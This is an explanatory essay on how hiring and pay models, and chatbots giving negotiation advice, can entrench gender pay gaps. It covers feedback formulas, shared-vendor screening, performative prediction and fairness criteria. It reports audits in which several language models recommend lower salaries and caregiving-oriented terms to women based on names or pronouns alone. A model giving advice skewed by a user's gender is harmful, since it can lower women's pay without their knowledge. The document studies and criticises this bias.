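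One explanation is that recruiters can treat silence about past pay as a sign of low pay, much as a model without a gender column can use a part-time spell as a proxy for gender. In the pay example, a man gains by mentioning his 100, while a woman is better off not disclosing her 85. Men are 12 percentage points more likely than women to volunteer their past pay, according to IZA's *Do salary history bans really help level the playing field*. Agan and colleagues found that recruiters did think worse of candidates who stayed silent, although an earlier version of the paper, by Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2022), reports that they penalised silent women less than silent men.

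Tunc notes that most earlier studies found benefits, and suggests that laid-off workers may fare differently because they are in a weaker position than people who choose to change jobs. The data do not show who disclosed their pay, so Tunc could not test whether withholding it caused the result. On current evidence, bans probably bring modest benefits to women who move between jobs and may harm women who are out of work. Tunc's finding is recent and needs to be replicated with other data before lawmakers repeal a ban because of it.

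Laws restricting other information have also had mixed effects. Tunc cites research in which bans on checking job applicants' credit histories helped people in financial trouble find work but made Black job seekers 7 to 16% slower to find it. When employers know less about individuals, they may rely more on their beliefs about groups.

### When a gap fades, persists or grows

A simple formula for the pay example combines the main influences on a gap. Suppose workers change jobs every round, and a model trained on the latest payrolls predicts the current gap between men and women. A share *s* of firms copy the prediction, so the gap at those firms stays as it was. The other firms close a fraction *c* of it. If the gap is *g*, the new average across all firms is

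*s* × *g* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *c*) × *g* = [1 − *c*(1 − *s*)] × *g*

Women may also respond to low pay by training less or by giving up on better jobs, which lowers their later pay. Let this discouragement add a fraction *k* of the gap each round. The gap is then multiplied each round by

1 − *c*(1 − *s*) + *k*

If the multiplier is below 1 the gap fades, at 1 it persists, and above 1 it grows. With *c* at 0.2, a gap of 15 develops like this:

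| Share of firms that copy (*s*) | Discouragement (*k*) | Multiplier | Gap after 5 rounds | Gap after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.95 | 11.6 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.08 | 1.03 | 17.4 | 20.2 |

No firm in this table wants to pay women less. Copying alone slows the pay gap's decline from 20% a round to 5%, and stops it if every firm copies. The gap grows only if discouragement outweighs the correction, which happens when *k* is greater than *c*(1 − *s*). With *c* at 0.2 and *k* at 0.08, the gap grows when more than 60% of firms copy.

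Copying also makes new discrimination more damaging. Suppose some prejudiced employers add 1 to the gap every round. With no copying, the gap levels off at 5, where the 20% correction removes 1 a round. If three quarters of firms copy, the correction is only 5%, so the same prejudice produces a gap that levels off at 20.

An auditor who compares people who do equal work will miss the part of the gap caused by discouragement, because a woman who gave up on training may now do work that is really worth less than 100.

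The formula assumes that workers mix freely among firms. If nobody changed employer, women at the copying firms would stay 15 behind forever, and with *s* at 0.75 the average gap could never fall below 11.25. The formula also has no tipping point like the 27% threshold in Coate and Loury's model, where a brief push can have a lasting effect. Projecting a 3% rise over fifty rounds would be unrealistic, because people would leave, sue or organise long before then.

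### One vendor for many employers

A large share of firms can copy one another without meaning to, because they may buy their software from the same supplier. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of one such supplier, pymetrics. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022.

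Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants whose results resembled the employees' results. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of the applications for a position, and employers were unlikely to consider those applications further.

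American regulators may investigate a hiring process if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. But Bommasani and colleagues argue that the test should apply to each position separately, as the official guidelines intend. Tested this way, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants, and these positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and these positions received 14.7% of all applications from Asian people.

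These disparities arose even though the games did not ask about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. They may be underestimates, because most applicants did not state their race and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants did.

Many of the same people were rejected repeatedly. Among those who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If four unconnected employers each rejected 41.8% of applicants at random, about 3% would be rejected by all four. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, compared with about one in 6,000 under the same assumption. Because some positions are more selective than others, Bommasani and colleagues repeated the comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and repeated rejection was still well above what chance would produce.

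They also looked at an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that study, the number of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in other ways, including job types and countries, but the contrast suggests the shared supplier is responsible.

Only 42 models served more than one company, so most of these employers were not using the same model. But pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them, so one poor performance could count against someone at every client for most of a year. In a simulation with 939 applicants and 495 models, every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people applying to a plausible range of jobs would need to make 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere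 below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

This is strong evidence that a shared supplier can link decisions that look separate, but it doesn't establish that gaps grow, because the study has no data on pay and did not follow groups over time. The study also has no independent measure of who would have done the job well, so some of the repeated rejections may have been correct. A loop might form, since people hired on a model's recommendation may later be among the employees pymetrics uses to train its next model. A language model that many people consult about pay could similarly link their decisions.

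Shared software also worsens the problem of selective labels. If every employer rejects the same people, none of them learns how well those people would have done the job.

### When retraining settles

Economists worried about predictions that affect their own outcomes long before machine learning existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because people would react to any authoritative forecast. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that this was too pessimistic. If the outcome changes with the forecast without jumps, at least one forecast will come true even after it is published.

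Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea from there to machine learning. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Ordinary theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source, whatever model people use. In performative prediction, the source depends on the model, so that using model θ produces data with a distribution D(θ). This allows two different senses in which a model can be the best available:

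- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model fits the data that its own use produces any better.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if no other model would have a lower error after deployment, when each is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the latest records, putting it to use, and repeating. If this process settles, it settles on a stable model. A theorem by Perdomo and colleagues, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, gives a condition under which it always will:

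ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, which is how far they can shift when the model changes by one unit. The number γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the model moves away from its best fit. The number β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the error. Retraining settles on a stable model if the data do not react too strongly to the model. Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

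In the pay example, suppose the model predicts a single number, women's average pay, and we measure its squared error. Then γ and β are both 2, and the condition becomes ε < 1. Raising the prediction by 1 raises women's average pay in the next round by 1 − *c*(1 − *s*) + *k*, so the sensitivity ε equals the gap multiplier. If it is below 1, retraining settles at 100 wherever it starts. If every firm copies and there is no discouragement, it equals 1 and the condition fails. Any figure is then stable, whether 70, 85 or 100, because the firms will pay whatever the model predicts.

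But meeting the condition does not guarantee a just result. Suppose that half of firms pay women what the model predicts and the other half are prejudiced and always pay women 85. The sensitivity is now 0.5, so retraining is certain to settle. If the first model predicts 100, the fair figure, half of women earn 100 and half earn 85, so the next model predicts 92.5. The one after that predicts 88.75, then 86.9, and so on down to 85. Retraining has replaced a fair prediction with the prejudiced firms' figure, and the theorem guarantees that it would reach that figure from any starting point.

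Once the model is stable, the usual checks reveal no problem. A developer who collects new data and refits the model gets the same one again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected while such a model is in use are always consistent with it. The data also don't show what people would earn, or how many would train, if employers used a different model.

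Choosing the performatively optimal model would not solve the problem. If every firm copies, 85 and 100 are equally optimal. In Coate and Loury's model, this criterion can favor the worse outcome. Suppose a predictor estimates each worker's chance of being qualified from group membership alone. If 10% of the group are qualified, its average squared error is 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9). If 55% are, the error is about 0.25 (0.55 × 0.45). A developer who cared only about accuracy after deployment would prefer the outcome in which hardly anyone trains and nobody gets promoted, because those workers are easier to predict.

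A model can have a low error because it has learned how people behave, or because its use has pushed them to behave predictably. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the second route steering. A firm that reports only the error rate has not shown which of the two it achieved.

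## Language models that give pay advice

A job seeker can now ask a chatbot what salary to request, even if no employer has built a pay model. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of internet text. That text carries the stereotypes and past inequities of the people who wrote it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) contrasts training on such a collection with training on a single company's hiring records.

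### How a pay gap gets into a text model

A language model can link pay to gender without a gender column, because ordinary text is full of clues to gender. Suppose the salaries mentioned for a certain job in the training text average 100 after "he" and 85 after "she". A model that has learned to continue this text will tend to give a lower figure after "she", for the same reason that the payroll model predicted 85. A first name can have the same effect, because it is a proxy for gender. The model can also learn gender roles this way. If writers mention childcare more often when discussing working mothers than working fathers, the model will too.

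The user may not need to give a name. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* that an assistant that remembers earlier conversations has probably already learned the user's gender.

After this first stage, developers train the model further to answer questions helpfully and avoid offensive replies. This post-training can weaken, strengthen or reverse what the model learned from the text, so nobody can infer a chatbot's advice from the internet's stereotypes alone. Researchers instead audit the chatbot by sending the same question many times, changing only the clues to gender, and comparing the answers.

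### Lower targets and different priorities

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) reports two audits of AI advice on job negotiations, totalling 86,000 queries. The first used 6,000 open-ended requests, modelled on what professionals in executive courses had typed into an AI coaching tool. The imaginary user was a man or a woman, aged 35 or 45, working as a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. Men received higher salary recommendations than women in all six combinations of age and occupation, by an average of $2,408.

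For the second audit, Born and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and sent 20,000 queries to each of four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Only first names and pronouns revealed gender. All four models recommended higher targets for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The average gap was $5,820, or about $2,500 without Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Born and colleagues put little weight on the average because the models differ so much.

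The models also suggested a wider negotiating range for men than for women. The difference between the top and bottom of Claude Sonnet 4.6's suggested range was $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women.

These gaps are hard to spot in individual answers because the answers vary a good deal anyway. The gap was between 0.14 and 0.56 standard deviations, depending on the model, so a randomly chosen man's answer would be higher than a randomly chosen woman's only about 54% to 65% of the time.

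None of the four models was among the strongest available in December 2026, and no comparable pay audit of the strongest models seems to have been published. Stronger models may give more equal advice, but there is no reason to assume that they do. The largest gap came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably the most capable of the four.

Salary was only part of the advice. In the open-ended audit, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in answers to women, as were 69% of those of parental leave. Men received 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of those of stock options and other equity. In the second audit, each model ranked a fixed list of 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. Ten ranked higher for women and 14 for men, leaving only wellness programmes without a significant difference. These were among the largest differences:

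| Ranked higher for women | Ratio of odds, women to men | Ranked higher for men | Ratio of odds, men to women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.3 | Stock options or equity | 1.6 |
| Parental leave | 2.3 | Relocation assistance | 1.6 |
| Flexible hours | 1.6 | Severance package | 1.4 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.5 | Salary increases | 1.3 |

Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with the traditional roles of breadwinner and caregiver. The more strongly people associated a term with caregiving, the less the models favoured it for men relative to women, with a correlation of −0.71 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The models had no information about anyone's family or wishes.

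### Favoured for the job but offered less

Some older models were more likely to hire women but offered them lower pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo attached different names or pronouns to 120 résumés and asked the models separately whether to hire the candidate, how qualified the candidate was, and how much to offer. Across all the models, women were 14% more likely to get the job, and they generally received higher ratings for their qualifications. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered them less on average. The pay gap was small, under 3 cents on the dollar across industries. Telling the models to be fair did not reliably reduce it.

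Newer models are less likely to favour men in hiring. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether 13 models would call applicants for an interview, using 48,048 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called men 1.9 percentage points more often than women. Of the twelve later models, ten favoured women and two showed no significant difference.

Three of those twelve models also appear in Born and colleagues' audit. Llama 3.3 70B favoured women for interviews, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini treated men and women about equally, but all three recommended lower salaries for women. The two audits used different jobs and prompts, so the comparison is imprecise, but an employer who checked only whether a model shortlists men and women equally could easily miss a gap in its pay advice.

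Post-training may explain the mixture. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten models before and after post-training. Women's advantage in hiring grew from roughly 3% to 13%, so most of it came from post-training rather than the original training text. Developers may have trained models not to turn women away, a familiar form of discrimination, without doing much about salary targets. This is a guess, since Wang and colleagues did not test pay and Born and colleagues could not tell which stage of training produced the pay gap.

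General tests can miss the problem as well. Sorokovikova and colleagues assigned four models from 2024 identities such as "female" or "Hispanic" and gave them a multiple-choice knowledge exam. Only 5 of 720 comparisons between identities showed a significant difference. When users with those identities asked the same models what salary to request in Denver, 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%) showed a significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold.

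Only 40 of the 400 comparisons were between men and women. The rest were between ethnic groups or between expatriates, migrants and refugees. Sorokovikova and colleagues also combined the identities with the highest averages into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher figures than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. They chose that pair to be extreme, so the result is weak evidence about typical users. Born and colleagues' audit is much stronger evidence on gender because it used far more queries and held the candidates' qualifications constant.

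Recruiters can also ask a model for a salary figure. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five older or smaller models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Each model made the estimates twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions.

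The versions also differed in wording, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman. Keita and colleagues swapped the names and the wording separately on a sample of 300 résumés. The masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight cases tested, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in four. Hiding applicants' names would therefore leave part of the gap if men and women describe themselves differently. But some of the wording may be relevant to pay, since a technical lead may do a different job from a people manager.

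An employer's wording can matter too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) audited six models that anyone can download and run, and found that they gave women lower scores as candidates when the job advert used assertive language. Language about cooperation and care partly reversed this.

### How advice could become data

Biased advice could feed back into later models in five steps, but researchers have measured only some of them:

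| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model recommends a lower salary to a woman than to a man | Born and colleagues measured this in four models |
| She asks for less than she otherwise would | Unmeasured for pay advice, but people absorb other biases from AI |
| Her employer pays her less | Unmeasured for AI advice, though earlier research links expectations to the results of negotiations |
| Her pay enters payrolls, salary surveys and online discussions | Unmeasured |
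| The next model learns from those records and texts | Tested only with biographies, in a very small model |

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the best evidence on the second step. Fifty people judged whether groups of faces were on average happy or sad. Half the groups were sad, but people called 53% of them sad. An image-recognition program trained on their answers classified 65% as sad. Another fifty people, who had no such bias overall beforehand, then saw the program's answer after giving each of their own. By the end, they were calling 61% of groups sad before seeing the program's answer. People who saw other humans' answers instead did not become more biased.

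The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it called every group sad. If 53% of the answers are "sad" and nothing in the pictures predicts which ones, always answering "sad" is the most accurate rule.

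A language model that gives its single most likely answer could exaggerate a pay gap in the same way. Suppose 53% of the texts about men in some job mention $90,000 and the rest $80,000, while the percentages are reversed for women. The averages differ by only $600, but the most likely answers differ by $10,000.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgement by repeatedly asking participants which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants then briefly saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. Afterwards they picked a white man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A comparison group who looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts. In a separate task, an accurate program improved people's judgement, so the danger comes from biased advice,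 not AI advice in general. People also underestimated how much a biased program had influenced them.

The influence can be stronger when people see a recommendation for the decision they are making. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose job candidates with help from a racially biased AI. They picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, whereas people without AI chose from the racial groups at equal rates. A woman deciding what salary to request may be harder to influence, because she has more at stake than the participants in these experiments and knows her current pay.

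Even if women follow the advice, the pay gap may not widen. Suppose a model recommends that men ask for 100 and women ask for 97. A woman who would have asked for 100 will ask for 3 less, but one who would have asked for 85, because that is what she earns now, will ask for 12 more. The audits compare the advice given to men and women but not what people would have requested on their own, so it is unclear whether chatbots are widening or narrowing the pay gap.

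If most women would otherwise have asked for 100, a small difference in advice could still matter. If half of them use the model and asking for 3 less lowers the salary by 1.5, women's average pay falls by 0.75, or 5% of the original gap of 15. That would cancel the 5% decline in the gap per round that remained when three quarters of firms copied a pay model.

### Training on a model's own text

Language models now produce some of the text that later models learn from, so the last step in the loop no longer depends only on what people write. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied the effect with a very small model and 27,752 real biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. They trained the model on the biographies, had it write new ones, trained it on those, and repeated the process five times. In one version of the experiment, the model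 continued the openings of real biographies, and in the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between the person's true profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. The gap in the table is the typical difference, in percentage points, between its accuracy for men and for women in the same profession. The knowledge score is the percentage of correct answers on a general exam with four options per question.

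| Round | 0 (human text) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing real openings: gap | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continuing real openings: knowledge score | 42.1 | 42.0 | 39.5 | 35.5 | 33.8 | 32.1 |
| Writing from examples: gap | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Writing from examples: knowledge score | 42.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 | 29.2 | 26.9 | 24.6 |

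When the model continued real openings, the gap grew by almost half. For nurses, it grew from 9 to 43 points in women's favour. When the model wrote from examples, the gap rose and then fell, but the fall was hardly an improvement, since by the fifth round the model did no better on the exam than random guessing.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before other signs of damage appear. The first round supports this, since the gap rose by about 3 points while the knowledge score barely changed. In later rounds, the model was clearly getting worse in other ways too. The researchers also point out that the model kept getting better at predicting its training text, but the model had generated more and more of that text, which made it easier to predict.

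The gap also grew when Proskurina and colleagues started each round from a fresh copy of the model, reaching 17.9 and 18.9 in the fifth round. Model-made text can therefore widen the gap even if errors do not build up inside one model. But the researchers discarded the earlier texts each time, whereas commercial developers can keep training on human writing. The researchers cite work in which keeping enough human writing prevented or slowed the general decline, but they did not test whether salary figures drift in the same way.

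### Is the advice merely realistic?

When a woman asks a language model what pay to request, the answer can affect what she earns. One defence of giving women lower figures is that they reflect the world as it is, since women do earn less on average and may on average care more about flexible hours. Those averages might make a lower figure an accurate forecast of her pay, but she asked for advice on what to request.

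A better version of the defence would appeal to her interests. If employers react badly to women who ask for as much as men, a lower request might be the safer choice. An adviser who believed that should tell her about the risk and let her decide whether to take it, which she can't do if she is given a lower number without an explanation.

The defence is more plausible for the other terms. Parental leave and remote work are valuable, and a woman who wants them may be glad of the suggestion. Born and colleagues answer that basing the suggestion on her gender alone is statistical discrimination, even if the group average is right. That alone may not persuade someone who thinks an adviser has to start from some assumption, but a chatbot can ask the user what matters to her, which takes almost no effort and is more informative than her name.

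Born and colleagues also argue that preferences depend partly on circumstances. They cite research in which men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly terms became more alike when the long-term cost in pay was made clear. Advice that puts flexible hours near the top of a woman's list without mentioning that cost may encourage the preference it is meant to serve. Men can also lose out, since a new father may hear less about parental leave.

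If a user tells a chatbot that they have two small children and want to be home by five, its advice should take this into account. Such personalisation is equally useful to men and women. When the advice depends on the user's name, however, the user is unlikely to notice. Although an employer can compare what it offers men and women, a job seeker never sees what the model would have told an identical candidate of the other sex.

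## Fairness criteria based on rates and errors

A job seeker can't see what a chatbot would have told an identical candidate of the other sex, but an auditor who has all of a model's decisions can compare how it treats men and women as groups. Researchers have turned these comparisons into fairness criteria, which are conditions a model either meets or fails.

Suppose, in a modified version of the pay example, that some employees are qualified for a senior pay grade and others are not, and a firm uses a model to decide who belongs in it. Let *D* = 1 if the model puts someone in the senior grade and *Y* = 1 if the person is labeled as belonging there. *G* is gender, either w for women or m for men. P(*D* = 1 | *G* = w) is the share of women whom the model puts in the grade. The condition after the vertical bar specifies the group for which the share is calculated.

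- **Demographic parity** requires the model to put the same share of women and men in the senior grade: P(*D* = 1 | *G* = w) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = m). The label plays no part.
- **Parity within permitted variables**, also known as conditional demographic parity, requires equal shares only among people who are alike in some respect *V* that the employer may take into account, such as experience: P(*D* = 1 | *V* = v, *G* = w) = P(*D* = 1 | *V* = v, *G* = m) for every value v.
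- **Equal opportunity** covers only people who belong in the grade according to the label. The model must find the same share of them among women as among men: P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = w) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = m). This share is the true positive rate, and the share it fails to find is the miss rate.
- **Equalised odds** requires equal opportunity and also a matching condition for people who do not belong in the grade: P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = w) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = m). This share is the false positive rate.
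- **Calibration within groups** applies to a model that gives each person a score *S*. Among people with the same score, equal shares of women and men must belong in the grade: P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = s, *G* = w) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = s, *G* = m) for every score s.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity. Equalised odds compares the share of qualified men and the share of qualified women whom a model promotes. It is easily confused with calibration, which compares how many of the promoted men and women are qualified, as a share of each group. A model can do equally well for men and women on one of these criteria but not the other.

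### One set of records, two possible truths

The firm employs 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Suppose that 500 of each are qualified for the senior grade, but past managers overlooked 200 of the qualified women, so the records show 500 men and only 300 women in it. An engineer trains a model that reproduces these records exactly:

| | Men | Women, judged by the records | Women, judged by true qualifications |
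|---|---|---|---|
| Share put in the senior grade | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Share qualified among those put in the grade | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share qualified among those left out | 0% | 0% | 29% |

An auditor who has only the records will find that the model satisfies equal opportunity, equalised odds and calibration, although it misses 200 qualified women. The model fails only one of the four criteria, demographic parity, because it promotes 50% of men and 30% of women.

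Promoting 500 men and 500 women would satisfy demographic parity and could include all 200 excluded women. But the criterion does not determine how many people to promote. If the firm can afford only 800 senior posts, parity means promoting 400 men and 400 women, which leaves 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women without promotions.

Demographic parity also does not determine which women to promote. Hardt and colleagues object that a firm can satisfy it by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. If this firm picked 200 more women at random from the 700 outside the grade, only about 57 would be qualified (200 × 200/700). To find the other qualified women, the firm would need better evidence about who can do the job.

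Suppose instead that 500 men but only 300 women are qualified, and the records are right. A model that reproduces the records makes no mistakes, while demographic parity forces the firm to make at least 200 mistakes. If it promotes 500 of each, 200 of the women are unqualified. If it promotes 300 of each, 200 qualified men are passed over. If it promotes 400 of each, 100 qualified men are passed over and 100 unqualified women are promoted. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw, since parity rules out even a perfect prediction whenever the groups' qualification rates differ.

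The payroll, the model and every figure an auditor could calculate from them are the same in both cases. Whether the firm should require parity or equalised odds therefore depends on what it believes about the label, and it cannot settle that from the records alone.

Allowing for experience does not solve the problem. Suppose 600 of the men and 200 of the women have at least ten years' experience. Among both men and women, 70% of those with this experience are in the senior grade, compared with 20% of the rest. This gives 500 men (420 + 80) and 300 women (140 + 160), as in the records. The model therefore satisfies parity within permitted variables if experience is permitted. But if 500 women are actually qualified, it still misses 200 of them, because past managers put too much weight on long service. Somebody has to decide whether experience justifies the gap before the criterion can be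 applied.

### Preserving or transforming bias

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a fairness measure bias-preserving if a model that reproduces its labels perfectly is certain to pass it, and bias-transforming otherwise. Equal opportunity, equalised odds and calibration are bias-preserving. Demographic parity and parity within permitted variables are bias-transforming, as is counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction had they belonged to another group. Of 20 measures listed in a 2018 review, 13 are bias-preserving.

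Wachter and colleagues also point out that equalised odds is a form of parity within permitted variables, with the label as the permitted variable. An employer who adopts it in effect accepts the past promotion decisions as a good reason for treating men and women differently. Wachter and colleagues want employers to make that choice openly and be ready to defend it.

Their main argument is legal. They read EU non-discrimination law as aiming at substantive equality, which means removing the disadvantages left by past treatment as well as treating everyone alike from now on. They argue that if a firm knows its past promotions disadvantaged women and still relies on a bias-preserving measure, it may give a claimant the evidence needed to start a case, and would then have to justify the disparity. They acknowledge that someone who saw nothing wrong with existing inequality could reject the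 argument.

One example is the grading system that England's exam regulator used in 2020, when the pandemic prevented students from sitting their A-levels. It fitted students' grades to their school's past results, so a strong student at a school with weak results could get a lower grade than she deserved. The system succeeded at reproducing past patterns, but Black, Asian and minority ethnic students and poorer students were more likely than others to lose marks.

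An auditor can check demographic parity from the decisions alone, but checking equalised odds requires everyone's outcome, and with selective labels some outcomes are unknown. Wachter and colleagues observe that a bank would often have to lend to some applicants at random to find out whether its system satisfies equalised odds in use.

The name "bias-transforming" makes these measures sound better than they may be. If the records are accurate and only 300 women are qualified, parity produces 200 mistakes. The experience example also shows that a bias-transforming measure can leave an old disadvantage unchanged. Wachter and colleagues themselves say that being bias-transforming does not make a measure appropriate, only that its use raises different questions.

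### Two worldviews

The disagreement over the label has a general form, which Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, described by separating what a decision-maker wants to know from what can be measured. A firm would like to promote people on their competence, which it cannot observe directly. It has appraisals, years of service and past grades. Friedler and colleagues call the unobserved qualities the construct space and the measurements the observed space. They set out two assumptions, or worldviews, about how these are related:

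- **What you see is what you get**: the measurements accurately reflect the qualities that matter. If the records put 300 women in the senior grade, then 300 are qualified.
- **We're all equal**: the groups are essentially alike in the qualities that matter. If 500 men are qualified, then about 500 women are, and the shortfall in the records comes from how managers judged them.

They prove that if the groups are alike, a procedure that treats them alike as groups does not discriminate. If they are not alike, it can wrong the group that does better on the qualities that matter, because some of its members lose out to less capable people from the other group. In the senior-grade case, if the firm promotes 400 men and 400 women, 100 qualified men miss out while 100 unqualified women get posts.

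"We're all equal" can also be a moral position. Somebody may accept that only 300 women are qualified today but hold that the firm should act as if the groups were equal, because the difference is due to circumstances outside the women's control, such as the firm having sent mostly men on its management courses. Friedler and colleagues explain that the choice then depends on the point in life at which one thinks people should have equal chances. The position is easier to defend for a place on a training scheme than for a post that requires the skills immediately. Promoting 200 women without offering them the training they missed could set them up to fail.

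The truth may also lie between the two worldviews. If 400 women are qualified, copying the records overlooks 100 of them, while promoting 500 of each gender includes 100 women who are not qualified. Friedler and colleagues allow for this possibility because unfair measurement can exaggerate a real difference.

Records cannot show which worldview is correct. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of reoffending. Arrest records can mislead, and the true rate is usually impossible to measure, so people have to assume one. But evidence can support some assumptions better than others. For example, an employer can have assessors review women's work without knowing who did it, much as Obermeyer and colleagues used blood tests to check health costs.

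### When a constraint makes a model more accurate

Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that if the data are biased, imposing a fairness criterion can lead to the most accurate model. Fairness criteria usually seem to reduce accuracy instead, because a model that has to satisfy an extra condition cannot fit its data as closely.

To apply their result to the senior grade, suppose that no model can identify qualified people perfectly. The features divide each gender into 500 "promising" people, of whom 80% are qualified, and 500 others, of whom 20% are. That makes 500 qualified people of each gender, as before. The managers recognised every qualified man but overlooked 40% of the qualified women, at random:

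| | Men recorded as senior | Women recorded as senior | Women truly qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 promising people of each gender | 400 | 240 | 400 |
| 500 others of each gender | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 300 | 500 |

A model trained in the ordinary way predicts the more common label for each kind of person. Most promising men have a senior label, so the model promotes them. Only 240 of the 500 promising women (48%) have one, so the model promotes no women. The share of qualified women who are overlooked therefore rises from two fifths under the managers to 100% under the model.

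Equal opportunity, still judged by the biased records, requires the model to find the same share of the men and women recorded as senior. If it found none of the women, it would have to find none of the men either, which would raise its recorded errors about men from 200 to 500. It makes fewer recorded errors overall by promoting the promising people of both genders, which finds 80% of the men recorded as senior (400 of 500) and 80% of the women (240 of 300). Compared with promoting no women, this slightly increases recorded errors about women, from 300 to 320. Judged by true qualifications, however, errors about women fall from 500 to 200, and no model with these features can do better.

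Blum and Stangl give an exact condition for when this works. Let *r* be the disadvantaged group's share of the population, η the share of people whom even the best model misjudges, and ν the share of the group's qualified members whom the records wrongly show as unqualified. If mislabelling is the only bias, the constraint recovers the best model when

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

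In the example, *r* is 0.5, η is 0.2 and ν is 0.4, so the left side is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2) = 0.28, and the condition holds. The first term represents the accurate records about men, which have to outweigh the misleading ones about women. If the disadvantaged group is no more than a third of the population and η is below a quarter, the condition holds even if the records mislabel almost all of the group's qualified members. When the condition fails, the model that best fits the records under the constraint promotes nobody.

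Equalised odds does not work here because it rules out the best model. According to the records, that model has a false positive rate of 20% for men (100 of 500) and 37% for women (260 of 700), which violates the criterion. But 160 of the 260 women counted as false positives are qualified, and the managers overlooked them.

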